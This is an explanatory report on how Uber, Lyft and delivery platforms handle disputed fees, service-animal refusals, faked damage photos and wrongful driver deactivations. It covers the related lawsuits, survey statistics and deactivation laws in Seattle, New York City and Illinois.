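|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's phone location | Away from the pickup point | Beside the car | GPS errors; the passenger may not share a location |
| Calls and messages | Driver tries to find the passenger | Passenger mentions the dog; driver doesn't call | A dishonest driver can make a token call |
| Car's movement | Stays in place | May stop briefly and move off | Traffic can force an honest driver to move |
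| The next few minutes | No new request, or one from elsewhere | New request from the same spot, and another driver picks her up | A passenger who was merely late may do the same |
| Driver's past no-shows | As common with service animals as without | Much more common with service animals | Few such rides per driver |

The location of the passenger's phone is probably the best evidence for cancelling the no-show fee. If her phone was beside the car for seven minutes, she showed up. But this doesn't prove that the driver refused her. An honest driver could wait in silence while a blind passenger stands 15 metres away, unable to find the car, and the two phones would record nearly the same locations as in a refusal. So the platform should decide the fee and the driver's penalty separately. It can refund the $5 on the location data alone, but it needs more evidence before it removes a driver.

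The driver's history can help with the second decision. Suppose 3% of his other passengers are recorded as no-shows, but six of his 20 passengers with service animals are. If the true rate were 3% for both groups, six or more no-shows among 20 passengers would happen by chance about once in 50,000 times. Blind passengers may miss cars more often, however, so it is fairer to compare his no-show rate for passengers with service animals with other drivers' rates for such passengers.

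Lyft's policy in Minnesota puts more of the risk on drivers. Lyft signed the Minnesota Department of Human Rights' *Conciliation Agreement and Release of Claims* (2026) in October 2025, while denying that it had broken the law. The agreement covers passengers who disclose a service animal in the app. A driver who tries to cancel on one of them sees a warning that refusing a passenger because of the animal is illegal. A driver who leaves without pressing "cancel" won't see the warning.

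Lyft permanently deactivates a driver who knowingly refuses a service animal, or after complaints "plausibly alleging" more than one refusal or instance of inferior service. The second rule requires no proof of either incident and has no stated time limit. If one in 200 rides with a service animal led to a mistaken but plausible complaint, a driver who completed 100 such rides would have about a 9% chance of getting at least two. That is a high risk for an honest driver, but passengers had good reason to want a strict rule. MacLeod complained about three drivers who refused her in 2023, and according to the Justice Department, all three continued to drive for Uber.

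### The cases against Uber and Lyft

In the second Uber case, the Justice Department seeks $125 million for passengers who complained to Uber or to the department, plus a civil penalty and changes to Uber's policies. Uber said publicly that it has zero tolerance for confirmed refusals and may permanently deactivate the drivers responsible, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Sued by DOJ Over Passenger Disability Discrimination* (2025). But a refusal logged as a no-show is hard to confirm.

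Uber argued that it is a technology company rather than a transport business, that the incidents were isolated among its many drivers, and that it isn't responsible for what drivers do. Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected all three arguments in her *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026). At that stage she had to assume that the allegations were true, so she decided only that the case could continue.

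The docket in *United States v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, published with Pollard (2025), runs to late October 2026. Uber filed its formal answer on 17 April. The two sides discussed what a settlement might look like at a conference on 11 August, but failed to reach one after nearly eight hours. They have to work out how to try a case with so many possible victims. The schedule set in March 2026 puts the jury trial on 15 February 2028, almost three years after MacLeod's $5 fee.

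The Justice Department (2026) brought a similar case against Lyft on 9 November, seeking $53 million and alleging that Lyft charged cancellation fees to passengers it had unlawfully refused. ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026) reports that Lyft disagrees with the allegations and points to its in-app warnings and its policy of deactivating drivers. James Rath, a passenger in the suit, says he complained through Lyft's chat about a driver who refused his guide dog, and that Lyft followed up only after he posted about it on social media; he received a $10 credit.

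### Photographs that anyone can fake

Cleaning fees usually depend on a photograph taken by the driver who will receive the money. Fortune (2018) reported a scam called "vomit fraud", in which Uber drivers sent in faked photos and collected $80 to $150. Uber added the fee to the passenger's bill without first asking whether the claim was true.

Passengers can sometimes expose crudely faked damage photos, but only if they see them. A passenger in a Fortune (2016) report pointed out that the mess in her driver's pictures was on the dashboard, a floor mat and the driver's door, though her group had sat in the back. LeeAnn Hicks, a non-smoker whom Lyft charged $150 for a cigarette burn, asked for the driver's statement and evidence and got no answer, according to Elliott Advocacy's *What's this $150 Lyft damage fee for cigarette burns?*. Lyft told her that an investigation had found the claim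 valid. The consumer advocate who took up her case found that the photos were low-resolution.

Platforms try to prevent false claims by asking drivers for more documents. In Britain, Uber (2019) required at least two photos within three business days and a dated receipt with the cleaner's name and address. DiDi also asks for a receipt. A receipt is a better safeguard than a third photo, because a driver who paid for cleaning gains little from the fee, and a reviewer can call the cleaner. But it doesn't show whether the mess was made by the passenger charged, the one before or after, or the driver.

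Frommer's passes on advice that passengers photograph the car's interior before and after each ride. Few people will do that for every trip, and the advice is of little use to blind passengers. It would be more practical for the platform to ask the driver for a photo at the start of a shift and ask the next passenger whether the car was clean.

Image generators make the problem worse because a forger no longer needs a real mess or editing skills. They also help customers and couriers deceive food delivery platforms. A customer could photograph a good meal and have software add mould or make cooked chicken look raw. A courier could generate a picture of a bag on the right doorstep and keep the food. In both cases the picture may be the platform's main evidence, and a wrong decision can leave a restaurant, courier or customer paying for the fraud.

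A platform could accept only pictures taken inside its app, which would record the time and place and make it harder to upload a generated file, though someone could still photograph a screen. For a delivery, it could check whether the courier's phone approached the address and how long it stayed there. Complaints about spoiled or undercooked food are harder to check, because the phone's location can't show whether the chicken was raw. The platform should give little weight to missing metadata, as in the flat tyre case.

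Platforms that use software to detect forged photos will also refuse some honest customers. Suppose 300 of 10,000 refund claims include a forged photo, and the software flags 90% of the forged photos and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 270 forgers and 485 honest customers. If the platform refuses every flagged claim, almost two-thirds of the people it refuses are honest. If it instead asks flagged customers for a second photo, and four-fifths of the honest ones can supply it, the platform refuses 97 honest customers, some of whom will already have thrown the food away.

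### Refund limits and closed accounts

Platforms can also detect refund abuse by counting how often somebody claims. The Justice Department alleges that Uber limits the credits a passenger can receive, flags accounts that reach the limit, and generally refuses them further refunds. Jeff Clark, who is blind, paid an extra $13 after a driver got lost. Uber acknowledged that the route was longer than expected but refused to refund him because his account had received too many credits. Some of those credits were for rides that drivers had refused because of his guide dog.

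Frequent claims justify a closer look, but they are poor evidence against a passenger whom drivers often refuse. Valerie Hyatt, another passenger in the complaint, used Uber about 19 times in October 2024, and drivers refused her at least four times. If the limit were six credits a year, she would reach it in about six weeks at that rate. Someone who travelled as often but had a problem on one ride in 50 would take well over a year to reach it. The limit was even harder to justify in Clark's case, because Uber already agreed with him about the route.

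Uber can also temporarily stop a passenger from requesting rides after repeated cancellations, and it permanently bans some passengers for breaking its rules. A ban may be necessary after an assault on a driver, but it is a strange response to a billing dispute. Fortune reported in 2018 that one passenger got her cleaning fee back but lost her account. Such cases may lead other passengers to pay a false $80 charge rather than dispute it.

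### How much procedure passengers need

A $5 fee is too small to justify a hearing but, like a courier's five-yuan deduction, it is rarely worth the time to contest. Under the 2022 settlement, Uber owed credits to more than 65,000 passengers but paid just over 1,000 for having complained, which gives a rough idea of how many don't complain. The department also alleges that many disabled passengers no longer report every refusal because they so rarely get a meaningful response.

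As with Meituan's late deliveries, an automatic exemption can protect people who never appeal. Before charging for a no-show, the software could check whether the passenger's phone was at the pickup point and drop the fee if it was. The platform could also have people review a random sample of undisputed fees to estimate how often the software is wrong. When a passenger complains and gets a refund, the platform can cover it instead of taking the money back from the driver, unless it finds that the driver lied.

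A long ban calls for stronger safeguards because some passengers have no other practical way to reach work or a doctor, and about two dozen local governments use Uber to provide publicly funded transport for disabled people. Passengers who depend on the service in these ways need notice, reasons and a human reviewer, much as drivers do, with the same exception for urgent danger.

Federal transport rules in the United States require a company to resolve disabled passengers' discrimination complaints promptly and fairly, and to give each complainant its response and its reasons. Two blind passengers in the Uber complaint say that the company never told them the results of its investigations. One of them, Ryan Dour, wants to know what the driver claimed so that he can respond. Uber could tell him without revealing the driver's address or the rest of the driver's record, and the driver should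 have the same chance to respond to Dour.

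## What is known about wrongful deactivation of Uber and Lyft drivers

Uber and Lyft drivers can lose their accounts over a complaint, a rejected document or a failed selfie check. Some of these deactivations are wrongful, and Uber has admitted this in at least one recent case, but nobody outside the companies knows how many are. The published figures measure reinstatements rather than errors, and they range from 3.5% of deactivated drivers in Chicago to 90% of the cases that a drivers' guild says it opened in New York.

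### From a flag to a locked account

In a presentation to Minnesota officials, Lyft (2023) gave three main reasons for deactivating drivers: safety, compliance and fraud. Lyft can lock an account while an employee investigates, and it says it hears from both the driver and the passenger. It then restores access or emails the driver to say the removal is permanent. A driver with an expired document may be able to fix the problem in the app.

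Uber promises to warn drivers "whenever possible", but may remove access without notice for legal or safety reasons. In a presentation in Minnesota, Uber (2023) listed what it treats as fraud: altering documents, giving false information, sharing an account, trying to cheat the identity check, and having several devices online at once under one account. Two phones online can mean that a driver has lent the account to somebody who never passed a background check, or that the driver has bought a new phone.

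That may be what happened to Gregory Hardin, whom Walk-Morris (2026) interviewed for *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs*, published by Capital & Main and the Economic Hardship Reporting Project. Hardin had driven for Uber for about two years and said his ratings were high. He said that after he logged in from a new iPhone, Uber flagged his account for being logged in on another device and deactivated it two weeks after he bought the phone. He wrote a long appeal and emailed repeatedly, but Uber did not reinstate him.

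This is Hardin's account, and Uber may have had other evidence. But Uber could easily check a suspicion like this by asking for a selfie from the new phone and seeing whether the old phone had kept accepting trips somewhere else. If it hadn't, there would be little reason to think a second person was driving.

### Appeals that people review

Both companies say that people are involved in appeals. Uber sends a deactivated driver an in-app message that gives the reason and lets the driver request a review and upload videos, photos or documents. Uber says that a "real person" evaluates every appeal. Its spokesperson repeated this to Walk-Morris, whose article also appears as POWER Orlando's *Rideshare drivers want a fair hearing before losing their jobs* (2026). Lyft's spokesperson told her that the company phones the driver during an investigation, or emails if nobody answers, and that the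 driver can then request a call or send documents.

A human reviewer can still be wrong. *Uber deactivation blunder* (Knowles and Green, 2026) describes a Chicago driver whose temporary driving licence Uber rejected as a fake. She phoned about eight times, and the first three representatives told her that an AI system had flagged it. Her appeal failed. Days after the reporters' television station contacted Uber, the company restored her account, apologised and paid her an estimate of three months' lost earnings. It said that a human, not AI, had "mistakenly determined the document was fraudulent". Both explanations could be true if software flagged the licence and a person then agreed.

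Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* describes a similar failure in Seattle. An immigrant couple bought a car for $50,000 to drive in shifts, and the mechanic who inspected it wrote 2021 on the form instead of 2022. The platform, which the union does not name, deactivated the account for fraudulent documents. The couple explained the mistake and sent a corrected form, but the platform rejected their appeal and treated the decision as final. A call to the mechanic would have confirmed the error. Having a person review an appeal seems to matter less than having that person check new information.

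Allegations of fraudulent information or documents account for a growing share of deactivations in Chicago. Knowles and Green found that the share rose from just under 20% in 2024 to almost 32% in 2025 and more than 41% in early 2026. Forgery may have increased, or the companies may be flagging more genuine documents. The city's records do not distinguish forged documents from genuine ones.

A lawsuit alleges that Uber failed to give California drivers the appeals process that state law requires (Kutner, 2026, *Uber Flouted Prop 22 With Lack Of Appeals Process, Suit Says*).

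### Chicago's 3.5%

Between 1 January 2019 and 20 July 2026, ride-hailing companies deactivated more than 30,000 drivers in Chicago, and about 3.5% of them, a little over 1,000 people, regained access. Capital & Main obtained the figures from the city, which does not record which company removed which driver.

The low rate could mean that the companies rarely make mistakes or that drivers rarely succeed in correcting them. The number of appeals would help show which, but the figures don't include it. The success rate for appeals would be about 35% if one driver in ten appealed, and 5% if seven in ten did.

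It is also unclear what counts as a reinstatement. NBC Chicago's *Chicago Rideshare* covers earlier city records on 20,659 drivers who lost their city chauffeur licence after a deactivation between 2019 and 2024. Only 3.7% had the licence reinstated. If the newer figure measures the same thing, a driver who found other work and never tried to return counts as not reinstated. Deactivations also rose by 1,300% over those five years, so many of the drivers had lost their accounts recently and had little time to get them back.

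### Surveys in California and Texas

Rideshare Drivers United's *Fired by An App* (2023) presents a survey of 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California. The drivers' group and the Asian Law Caucus, a civil rights organisation, ran the survey from April to July 2022. They recruited drivers through the group's members, Facebook advertisements and two community organisations that reached Chinese and Arabic speakers. Two-thirds of the drivers had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently, and 30% of those said they got no explanation. At each company, only 10% of deactivated drivers had won an appeal.

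Rideshare Drivers United acknowledges that deactivated drivers may have been more willing to answer the survey. The two-thirds figure is therefore probably too high for California drivers in general. It also doesn't measure wrongful deactivation, because it counts a driver removed for drunk driving the same as one removed by mistake. The survey is better evidence of how much harm a deactivation can do. Of the deactivated drivers, 18% said they lost their car afterwards, and 12% said they lost their home.

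Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) comes closer to measuring error. It includes a 2023 survey of 127 platform workers in Texas, some of whom delivered food or groceries rather than driving passengers. Forty had been deactivated, and nearly half of those said the platform eventually cleared them. Human Rights Watch takes this as a sign of "a high error rate", but notes that its sample doesn't represent other workers.

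The inference is weak. Nearly half of 40 people is fewer than 20, and even if the 40 were chosen at random, the true share could be anywhere from about a third to over 60%. A survey of platform workers will also tend to miss people whom a platform removed permanently, since many of them have left the work. Some of those it does reach may have been suspended only briefly while the platform investigated a report, which is how the process is supposed to work when a driver turns out to be innocent.

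### Drivers with a union behind them

The best records come from Seattle, where a 2021 city ordinance let drivers challenge deactivations with help from the Drivers Union. *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023) analyses about 1,400 of these cases from July 2021 to January 2023, and reports on a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. About 80% of the drivers the union assisted got their accounts back (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023, *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*).

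*FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes this result as platforms overturning 80% of deactivations "upon appeal", which omits the union's role. The union's help probably made a difference, because its staff could speak to drivers in their own languages and press the companies for details. But the union also seems to have selected its cases. In the first six months, nearly 3,000 drivers used the centre for all kinds of help. Staff identified 560 unwarranted deactivations and represented 479 drivers.

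Reinstatement doesn't always mean that the company was wrong. Over half of the Seattle cases involved what the researchers called minor issues. Some of these were mistakes, such as a false finding in a background check. Others were expired licences, and a driver who renews a licence and returns to work was not wrongly suspended.

The reinstatement rate also depends on when it was measured. By the end of 2021 the union had won back 140 accounts, equal to 29% of the drivers it had represented by then. The later figure of 80% may be higher even if the companies became no more generous, because many of the 2021 cases were probably still open. Drivers who got back on had waited a median of 111 days. At $200 a day, the amount Seattle's rules used when a company supplied no earnings records, 111 days comes to $22,200.

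Washington State has since replaced the city's system, and the new rules exclude some of the hardest cases. According to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*, Uber drivers cannot use the appeals process for deactivations that resulted from assault, harassment, discrimination, fraud, or driving under the influence. A high success rate among the remaining cases would be weak evidence about the excluded ones. The couple with the mistyped inspection form might not qualify today, since the platform called their error fraud. Teamsters Local 117's *Drivers Union celebrates fairness for Uber & Lyft drivers* (2025) reports that the union helped nearly 2,000 drivers get their jobs back, but does not give the number it tried to help.

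Reported reinstatement rates for deactivated drivers in New York differ widely. Documented's *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft’s ‘Unfair’ Driver Deactivation Practices* describes a survey by a legal defence fund in which 95% of 154 Uber drivers who had appealed were still locked out. In the same article, a drivers' guild says that its process reinstated more than 4,000 drivers in a year, or 90% of the cases it opened. Both figures could be correct, because drivers who are still locked out have more reason to answer a survey about deactivation, and the guild counts only the cases it opened.

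### What would give an error rate

These statistics can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the companies deactivate 10,000 drivers in a year, 2,000 (20%) of them wrongly. Of the deactivated drivers, 1,500 appeal alone, and 150 (10%) succeed. A union takes on another 250 cases that look strong and wins 200 (80%).

| Statistic | Drivers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivated drivers reinstated | 350 of 10,000 | 3.5% |
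| Appeals won without help | 150 of 1,500 | 10% |
| Appeals won with the union | 200 of 250 | 80% |
| Deactivations that were wrongful | 2,000 of 10,000 | 20% |

If only 500 of the deactivations were wrongful, or as many as 6,000, the first three rows could stay exactly the same.

Finding the number in the last row requires examining deactivations that nobody appealed. Uber or Lyft could draw 400 at random and give outside reviewers the full record without the original verdict. If the reviewers found 40 to be wrongful, the estimate would be 10%, give or take three percentage points. The reviewers would need a separate category for cases that the evidence can't settle, which may be common when a passenger and driver disagree about what one of them said. They should also examine a sample of complaints after which the company left the driver active, because a company can avoid wrongful deactivations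 by ignoring passengers' complaints.

As an easier first step, Uber and Lyft could publish how many drivers they deactivated for each type of accusation, how many of those drivers appealed and how many returned. They would have to count drivers who returned because the company had made a mistake separately from those who returned after renewing a document.

### Biased complaints and ratings

Errors may also fall more heavily on some drivers than on others. Half of the Californian drivers who reported racial discrimination by a customer said that the customer then filed a complaint against them. Ratings can have the same effect less visibly. On some Uber services, a driver whose average falls below 4.6 out of 5 risks deactivation. A driver with an average of 4.8 from 500 ratings would drop to 4.6 if 25 more of those passengers, or one in 20, gave one star instead of five out of prejudice.

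Uber (2026) says in the policy it filed in Colorado that it identifies customers who abuse ratings or complaints, often to get a refund, and tries to exclude their allegations from decisions about drivers' accounts. This should help protect drivers from a passenger who complains after every ride. It's less likely to catch a passenger who gives low ratings only to drivers with a foreign accent, unless Uber compares how the passenger rates different groups of drivers.

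The Californian survey found that some groups of drivers were much more likely than others to have ever lost access. The figure for East Asian drivers comes from Mission Local's account (2023).

| Group | Deactivated at least once |
|---|---|
| White drivers | 57% |
| Drivers of colour | 69% |
| East Asian drivers | 80% |
| Fluent in English | 61% |
| Limited English | 78% |
| No English | 86% |

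The last row covers only about 24 people. Recruitment may explain part of the pattern, because drivers who heard about the survey from a Chinese community organisation may have gone there for help with a deactivation. The percentages also don't account for hours worked, and drivers who carry more passengers have more chances to receive a complaint.

In the Seattle records, by contrast, drivers of colour and white drivers lost their accounts at similar rates, but drivers of colour got them back more often. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the companies deactivated drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. This is reasonable, since two groups can have equal deactivation rates but unequal rates of wrongful deactivation. But drivers of colour may also have got their accounts back more often because they had more paperwork cases, which are easier to win, or because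 they benefited more from the union's interpreters. Lyft called the method flawed because it left out drivers who used the company's own review.

Even without prejudice, the first person to report an incident can have an advantage. Anwar Abdella told Yoon-Hendricks that he stopped his car for a drunk passenger who was vomiting, and that she and her friend attacked him while he photographed the mess. He drove off without them, and they called the police, who soon found him not at fault. Uber had already deactivated him, and it restored his account almost 11 months later, after the resolution centre took up his case.

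### Face checks and Pa Edrissa Manjang

Uber's identity check asks a driver or courier for a selfie, which software compares with a photo on file. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire, England, in November 2019. The app did not regularly ask him for selfies at first, but the checks became more frequent, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. Uber Eats removed him in 2021, citing "continued mismatches".

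Repeated photo mismatches may all have the same cause. If the photo on file is poor, or the software does badly on a particular face, a tenth failure adds very little evidence to the first. Frequent checks also magnify small differences in accuracy. Suppose the software wrongly rejects drivers in one group once in 1,000 checks and drivers in another once in 100. Over 250 daily checks, about 22% of the first group would get at least one false rejection, compared with 92% of the second.

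Manjang sued in October 2021, alleging race discrimination. Uber tried and failed to have the employment tribunal throw out the claim. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* explains that the British regulator helped fund the case because it was concerned about the automated process. The regulator found that Uber Eats had not told him he was facing deactivation or given him an effective way to challenge it. Uber had restored his access in the meantime without fully explaining why.

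Manjang and Uber settled in March 2024, eight months before a planned 17-day hearing. Uber admitted no liability. It said that its checks include "robust human review" and, in a statement carried by theHRDIRECTOR, that automated face verification was not the reason Manjang lost access. The BBC notes that Microsoft, whose software Uber Eats used, had previously admitted that its face recognition works less well for people from ethnic minorities. That makes Manjang's allegation plausible, but as the law firm BCLP (2024) points out, the settlement meant the tribunal never tested whether the software was biased.

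When a driver fails a selfie check, the platform should verify their identity in a different way, such as through a short video call or by checking their passport at an office. Either method would also catch someone using a borrowed account.

### The danger of leaving a driver active

The companies have good reason to act quickly, because a driver who has assaulted one passenger could be alone with another within minutes. Drivers face danger too. Human Rights Watch cites Uber's record of 24,000 assaults and threats of assault against its drivers from 2017 to 2020. Uber removed 80,000 drivers after background checks, according to its safety report for 2019 and 2020, which Capital & Main cites in *Striking Back*. Some of those drivers were presumably dangerous, but the total doesn't show how many. The Seattle cases include drivers whose checks flagged accidents that weren't their fault.

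The risk of assault can justify suspending a driver immediately, but it doesn't justify a slow review. Suppose 1,000 drivers face credible reports of assault, half of the reports are true, and 2% of the guilty drivers would assault someone else within a week if they kept working. Suspending all 1,000 for a week prevents ten assaults. If each driver earns $200 a day, the 500 innocent drivers lose $700,000 in total, or $70,000 for each assault prevented. Most people would probably accept that. If the review takes 111 days, the innocent drivers lose $11.1 million. The extra 104 days protect nobody if a one-week review would have been just as accurate.

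Deciding whether to deactivate a driver permanently is harder, because requiring stronger proof will return some dangerous drivers to the road. Lyft raised this objection to a New York City bill, according to Work-Bites' *App Drivers Demand NYC Law Protecting Their Rights*, arguing that the burden of proof could force crime victims to relive traumatic events by testifying, or else risk the driver's return.

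That is a serious objection to live testimony in assault cases, but such cases were a small part of the Seattle union's work. In 2021, about 3% of the drivers it represented faced an allegation of sexual or violent misconduct, and 86% faced no allegation of egregious misconduct. The share among all deactivated drivers may be higher, since the union chose whom to represent. Video can sometimes spare a victim from testifying, and it can also clear a driver. Several drivers in the Californian survey said they had offered dashcam footage, but Uber or Lyft had declined it or rejected their appeal anyway. Drivers can now submit video through Uber's review page, but Uber doesn't publish how often video changes the decision.

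## Deactivation laws in Seattle, New York City and Illinois

In most of the United States, Uber and Lyft decide how much of the evidence a deactivated driver sees and whether the driver's own video counts. Seattle, New York City and Illinois have passed laws to limit this discretion. Both cities treat delivery workers and ride-hailing drivers separately, so the laws are easy to confuse.

| Law | Who it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
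|---|---|---|
| Seattle: App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance | Couriers and some other app workers, but not ride-hailing drivers | In force since January 2025; an appeals court refused to block it |
| New York City: Local Law 52 | Uber and Lyft drivers | A federal judge blocked it in July 2026; appeal pending |
| New York City: Local Law 34 | Delivery workers | Due to take effect in January 2027; Uber, Instacart and Amazon have sued |
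| Illinois: Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act | Ride-hailing drivers | Signed in August 2026; sets up bargaining over deactivation |

### What Seattle requires before a deactivation

Seattle passed its ordinance in August 2023. It treats a temporary block as a deactivation too, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the city's guide to the law. The Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), a federal appeals court ruling, reproduces the main section. Before most deactivations, a company must:

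- give workers a written policy that is specific enough for them to know what counts as a violation and how to avoid one;
- make sure the policy is reasonably related to safe and efficient operations;
- carry out a fair and objective investigation;
- show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that the violation happened;
- apply the rule and the penalty consistently;
- keep the penalty in proportion to the offence, allowing for such things as the worker's past record.

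Some automated verdicts would fail even the modest "more likely than not" standard of proof. In tests on rides that drivers had cancelled, for example, most of RideJudge's "malicious" verdicts were wrong.

The ordinance also lists eight kinds of policy that are not reasonably related to safety and efficiency. A company can't deactivate couriers for working too few hours, turning down offers, cancelling with cause, contacting the company, speaking out about pay or conditions, or asserting their legal rights. It can't rely on a background check or traffic record unless there is egregious misconduct or another law requires it. It also can't deactivate anyone solely because of an average customer rating.

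An app would break Seattle's ordinance if it removed every courier whose average rating fell below 4.6, but the Ninth Circuit noted that a company may still act on ratings if it also reviews the comments that came with them. Seattle was worried that ratings reflect racial bias, and reading the comments may not remove that bias because they come from the same customers. The comments do give the company something to check. A one-star rating can come with "food was cold" or "stole my drink", and only the second is a reason to remove a courier.

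Seattle wrote these rules partly because it believed companies were using algorithms to deactivate workers automatically. The clause on investigations doesn't mention software, but it requires companies to view the facts neutrally and investigate thoroughly enough to justify the deactivation. A software flag that nobody checked would probably not meet those requirements.

A company must normally notify the courier before the deactivation and provide the records that support it. The courier then has 90 days to use the company's internal appeal, and can sue after the company's first response or 14 days after filing the appeal.

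The main exception is for egregious misconduct: endangering someone's physical safety, intentionally causing economic harm, or threatening, harassing or abusing someone. The company can then deactivate the worker first and investigate afterwards, normally within 14 days. Under Seattle's earlier system, reinstated ride-hailing drivers had waited a median of 111 days.

Until 31 May 2027, the Seattle Office of Labor Standards can investigate whether a company gave notice, provided records and followed the required steps, but not whether it had a permissible reason. Its *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) reports that 249 workers sought information in the first 14 months. The office helped more than 30 return to work and made companies rerun the process in more than 20 cases. These numbers are small, and they don't give an error rate, since a company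 can rerun the process properly and reach the same decision. Companies must also send the office aggregated data every quarter, which might eventually fill some gaps in what outsiders know.

### Is a deactivation policy speech?

Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, sued in 2024, shortly before the ordinance took effect. In their appeal, they objected to having to give workers a written policy reasonably related to safety and efficiency, but did not challenge the ban on unwarranted deactivations. They argued that writing a policy is speech, so Seattle was forcing them to speak and controlling what they said. They also argued that the wording was too vague to follow. A trial judge refused to suspend the ordinance during the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that refusal on 4 March 2026.

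Judge Richard Clifton, writing for the majority, reasoned that the ordinance regulates the act of deactivating a worker, which expresses no message, and that any effect on speech is incidental. He compared the ordinance to a ban on racial discrimination in hiring, which requires an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign but is still a law about hiring. Uber and Instacart can still tell workers, alongside the policy, that they disagree with the city.

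Clifton added that even if the policy is speech, it is commercial speech, which has weaker protection. A government can require a business to disclose uncontroversial facts about its service if the disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. Clifton thought the written policy met this test because it tells workers what could make them lose their income and can fit on a single web page. Uber and Instacart had relied on two rulings against laws that made social media companies report to the government on subjects such as hate speech and content harmful to children. Clifton said those laws were different because they required companies to give opinions on controversial public issues, while Seattle's law concerns working terms.

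Judge Mark Bennett agreed that the ordinance was clear enough but dissented on the free speech question. He thought a company writing a deactivation policy has to publish its opinion on how to balance safety against efficiency, a balance on which customers, workers and shareholders would disagree. He also pointed out that, until June 2027, the city can fine companies over their policies but not over unwarranted deactivations, which makes it hard to call the speech incidental. He found the majority's reasoning circular because, on his reading, the ordinance forbids a company to write a policy allowing deactivation for reasons unrelated to safety or efficiency, and then to break its own policy, but doesn't directly forbid such deactivations. He would have sent the case back to the trial judge to apply the test for commercial speech.

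Bennett makes a good point about the fines, although workers can already sue over the deactivations themselves. The charge of circularity seems weaker. The ordinance prohibits "any rule or policy that would result in a deactivation" based on hours worked, so a company that removed couriers for working too little would apparently violate it even without a written policy.

Uber and Instacart asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its March decision. Seattle opposed the request in June, arguing that the companies were trying to turn an ordinary worker-protection law into a speech case, according to Law360's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Even if the decision stands, it establishes only that the companies are unlikely to win, because the case has not gone to trial.

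### New York City's just-cause law

New York's law for Uber and Lyft drivers began as Intro 276, a bill that the city council passed 40 to 7 in December 2025. Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it on his last day in office, according to amNewYork's *'Unfair deactivation' ban bill designed to protect NYC rideshare drivers*. He objected that it would create an expensive and unwieldy bureaucracy to handle drivers' claims. Khafagy (2026) reported in *City Council Passes New Taxi Worker, Security Worker, and Street Vendor Safeguards* that the council overrode the veto 46 to 5 on 29 January 2026. The bill became Local Law 52.

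According to the council's summary on intro.nyc's *Wrongful deactivation of high-volume for-hire vehicle drivers* (2024), a company may deactivate a driver only for just cause, for a genuine economic reason, or because another law requires it. The company has to prove that it had one of these grounds. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2026), published in July, would define an economic reason as either a fall in the company's sales or profit, with cuts in proportion to that fall, or the company's departure from the city.

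The rules leave the standards of conduct to Uber and Lyft. In Seattle, a company can't remove workers for turning down orders. In New York, it could apparently keep a strict rule against turning down orders, but it would have to convince someone outside the company that breaking the rule justified deactivating an account. It would also need a policy of progressive discipline, which means using lighter penalties before deactivation.

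A driver would normally get 14 days' notice before deactivation. The notice would have to identify the trip, describe what the driver supposedly did, give the substance of any complaint and name the rule at issue. Within five days after the deactivation, the company would have to send a final notice confirming the reasons. It would also have to give the driver an information packet, including the full text of any relevant customer ratings and complaints, with identifying details removed.

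Uber and Lyft could withhold their fraud-detection methods too. But they would have to log what they left out of the packet and, on request, show the department, an arbitrator or a court anything they redacted from a notice. An outsider could then check whether the secrecy was necessary.

The 14-day notice requirement does not apply to egregious misconduct, account sharing, repeated fraud, conduct too outrageous for discipline to correct, or a driver who poses an unreasonable risk to safety. These exceptions are broad. For example, Uber could still remove Gregory Hardin without warning if it took his new iPhone as a sign that he was sharing his account. But it would have to give him detailed reasons within five days and prove them if he challenged the decision.

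A driver could respond in several ways:

- ask the company for an informal resolution, which has a 15-day deadline unless both sides extend it;
- complain to the department, which would have to bring the case before the city's administrative tribunal;
- bring a private claim, which would almost always go to arbitration, because Uber's and Lyft's contracts require it.

A driver who won could get the account back and recover lost earnings and tips. If the company had a valid reason but sent a late or incomplete notice, the driver would get $500 and no reinstatement. That is two and a half days' earnings for someone who makes $200 a day, so it gives companies only a mild incentive to send complete notices on time.

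### One report of dangerous driving

Suppose a passenger in New York reports at 9 p.m. on a Monday that the driver ran a red light and nearly hit a cyclist. The New York column below assumes that Local Law 52 and the proposed rules are in force. Seattle's ordinance doesn't cover ride-hailing, so in the Seattle version a customer makes the same complaint after watching a courier arrive.

| | Courier in Seattle | Driver in New York |
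|---|---|---|
| Immediate loss of access | Only for egregious misconduct, or where a law or court order requires it | For less than 72 hours while the company investigates; longer if the driver poses an unreasonable risk |
| If the company can't remove the worker at once | Courier works until the company has investigated and given notice | Driver works through a 14-day notice period |
| Evidence | Records that support the deactivation | Substance of the complaint in the notice; redacted comments in the packet |
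| Return to work | If the company reverses its verdict or the courier wins in court | If the company reverses its verdict, or a tribunal or arbitrator finds no just cause |

In Seattle, a company probably has to investigate before deactivating a courier who is reported for running a red light and nearly hitting a cyclist. Endangering a third person can count as egregious misconduct, but the definition excludes non-criminal moving violations unless the courier has had more than three violations or at-fault collisions in the past three years. Running a red light is normally a non-criminal violation, though driving recklessly enough can make it a crime. If the company does have to investigate, it may struggle to show that the report is more likely true than false, because GPS data can show how fast the courier crossed the junction but not what colour the light was.

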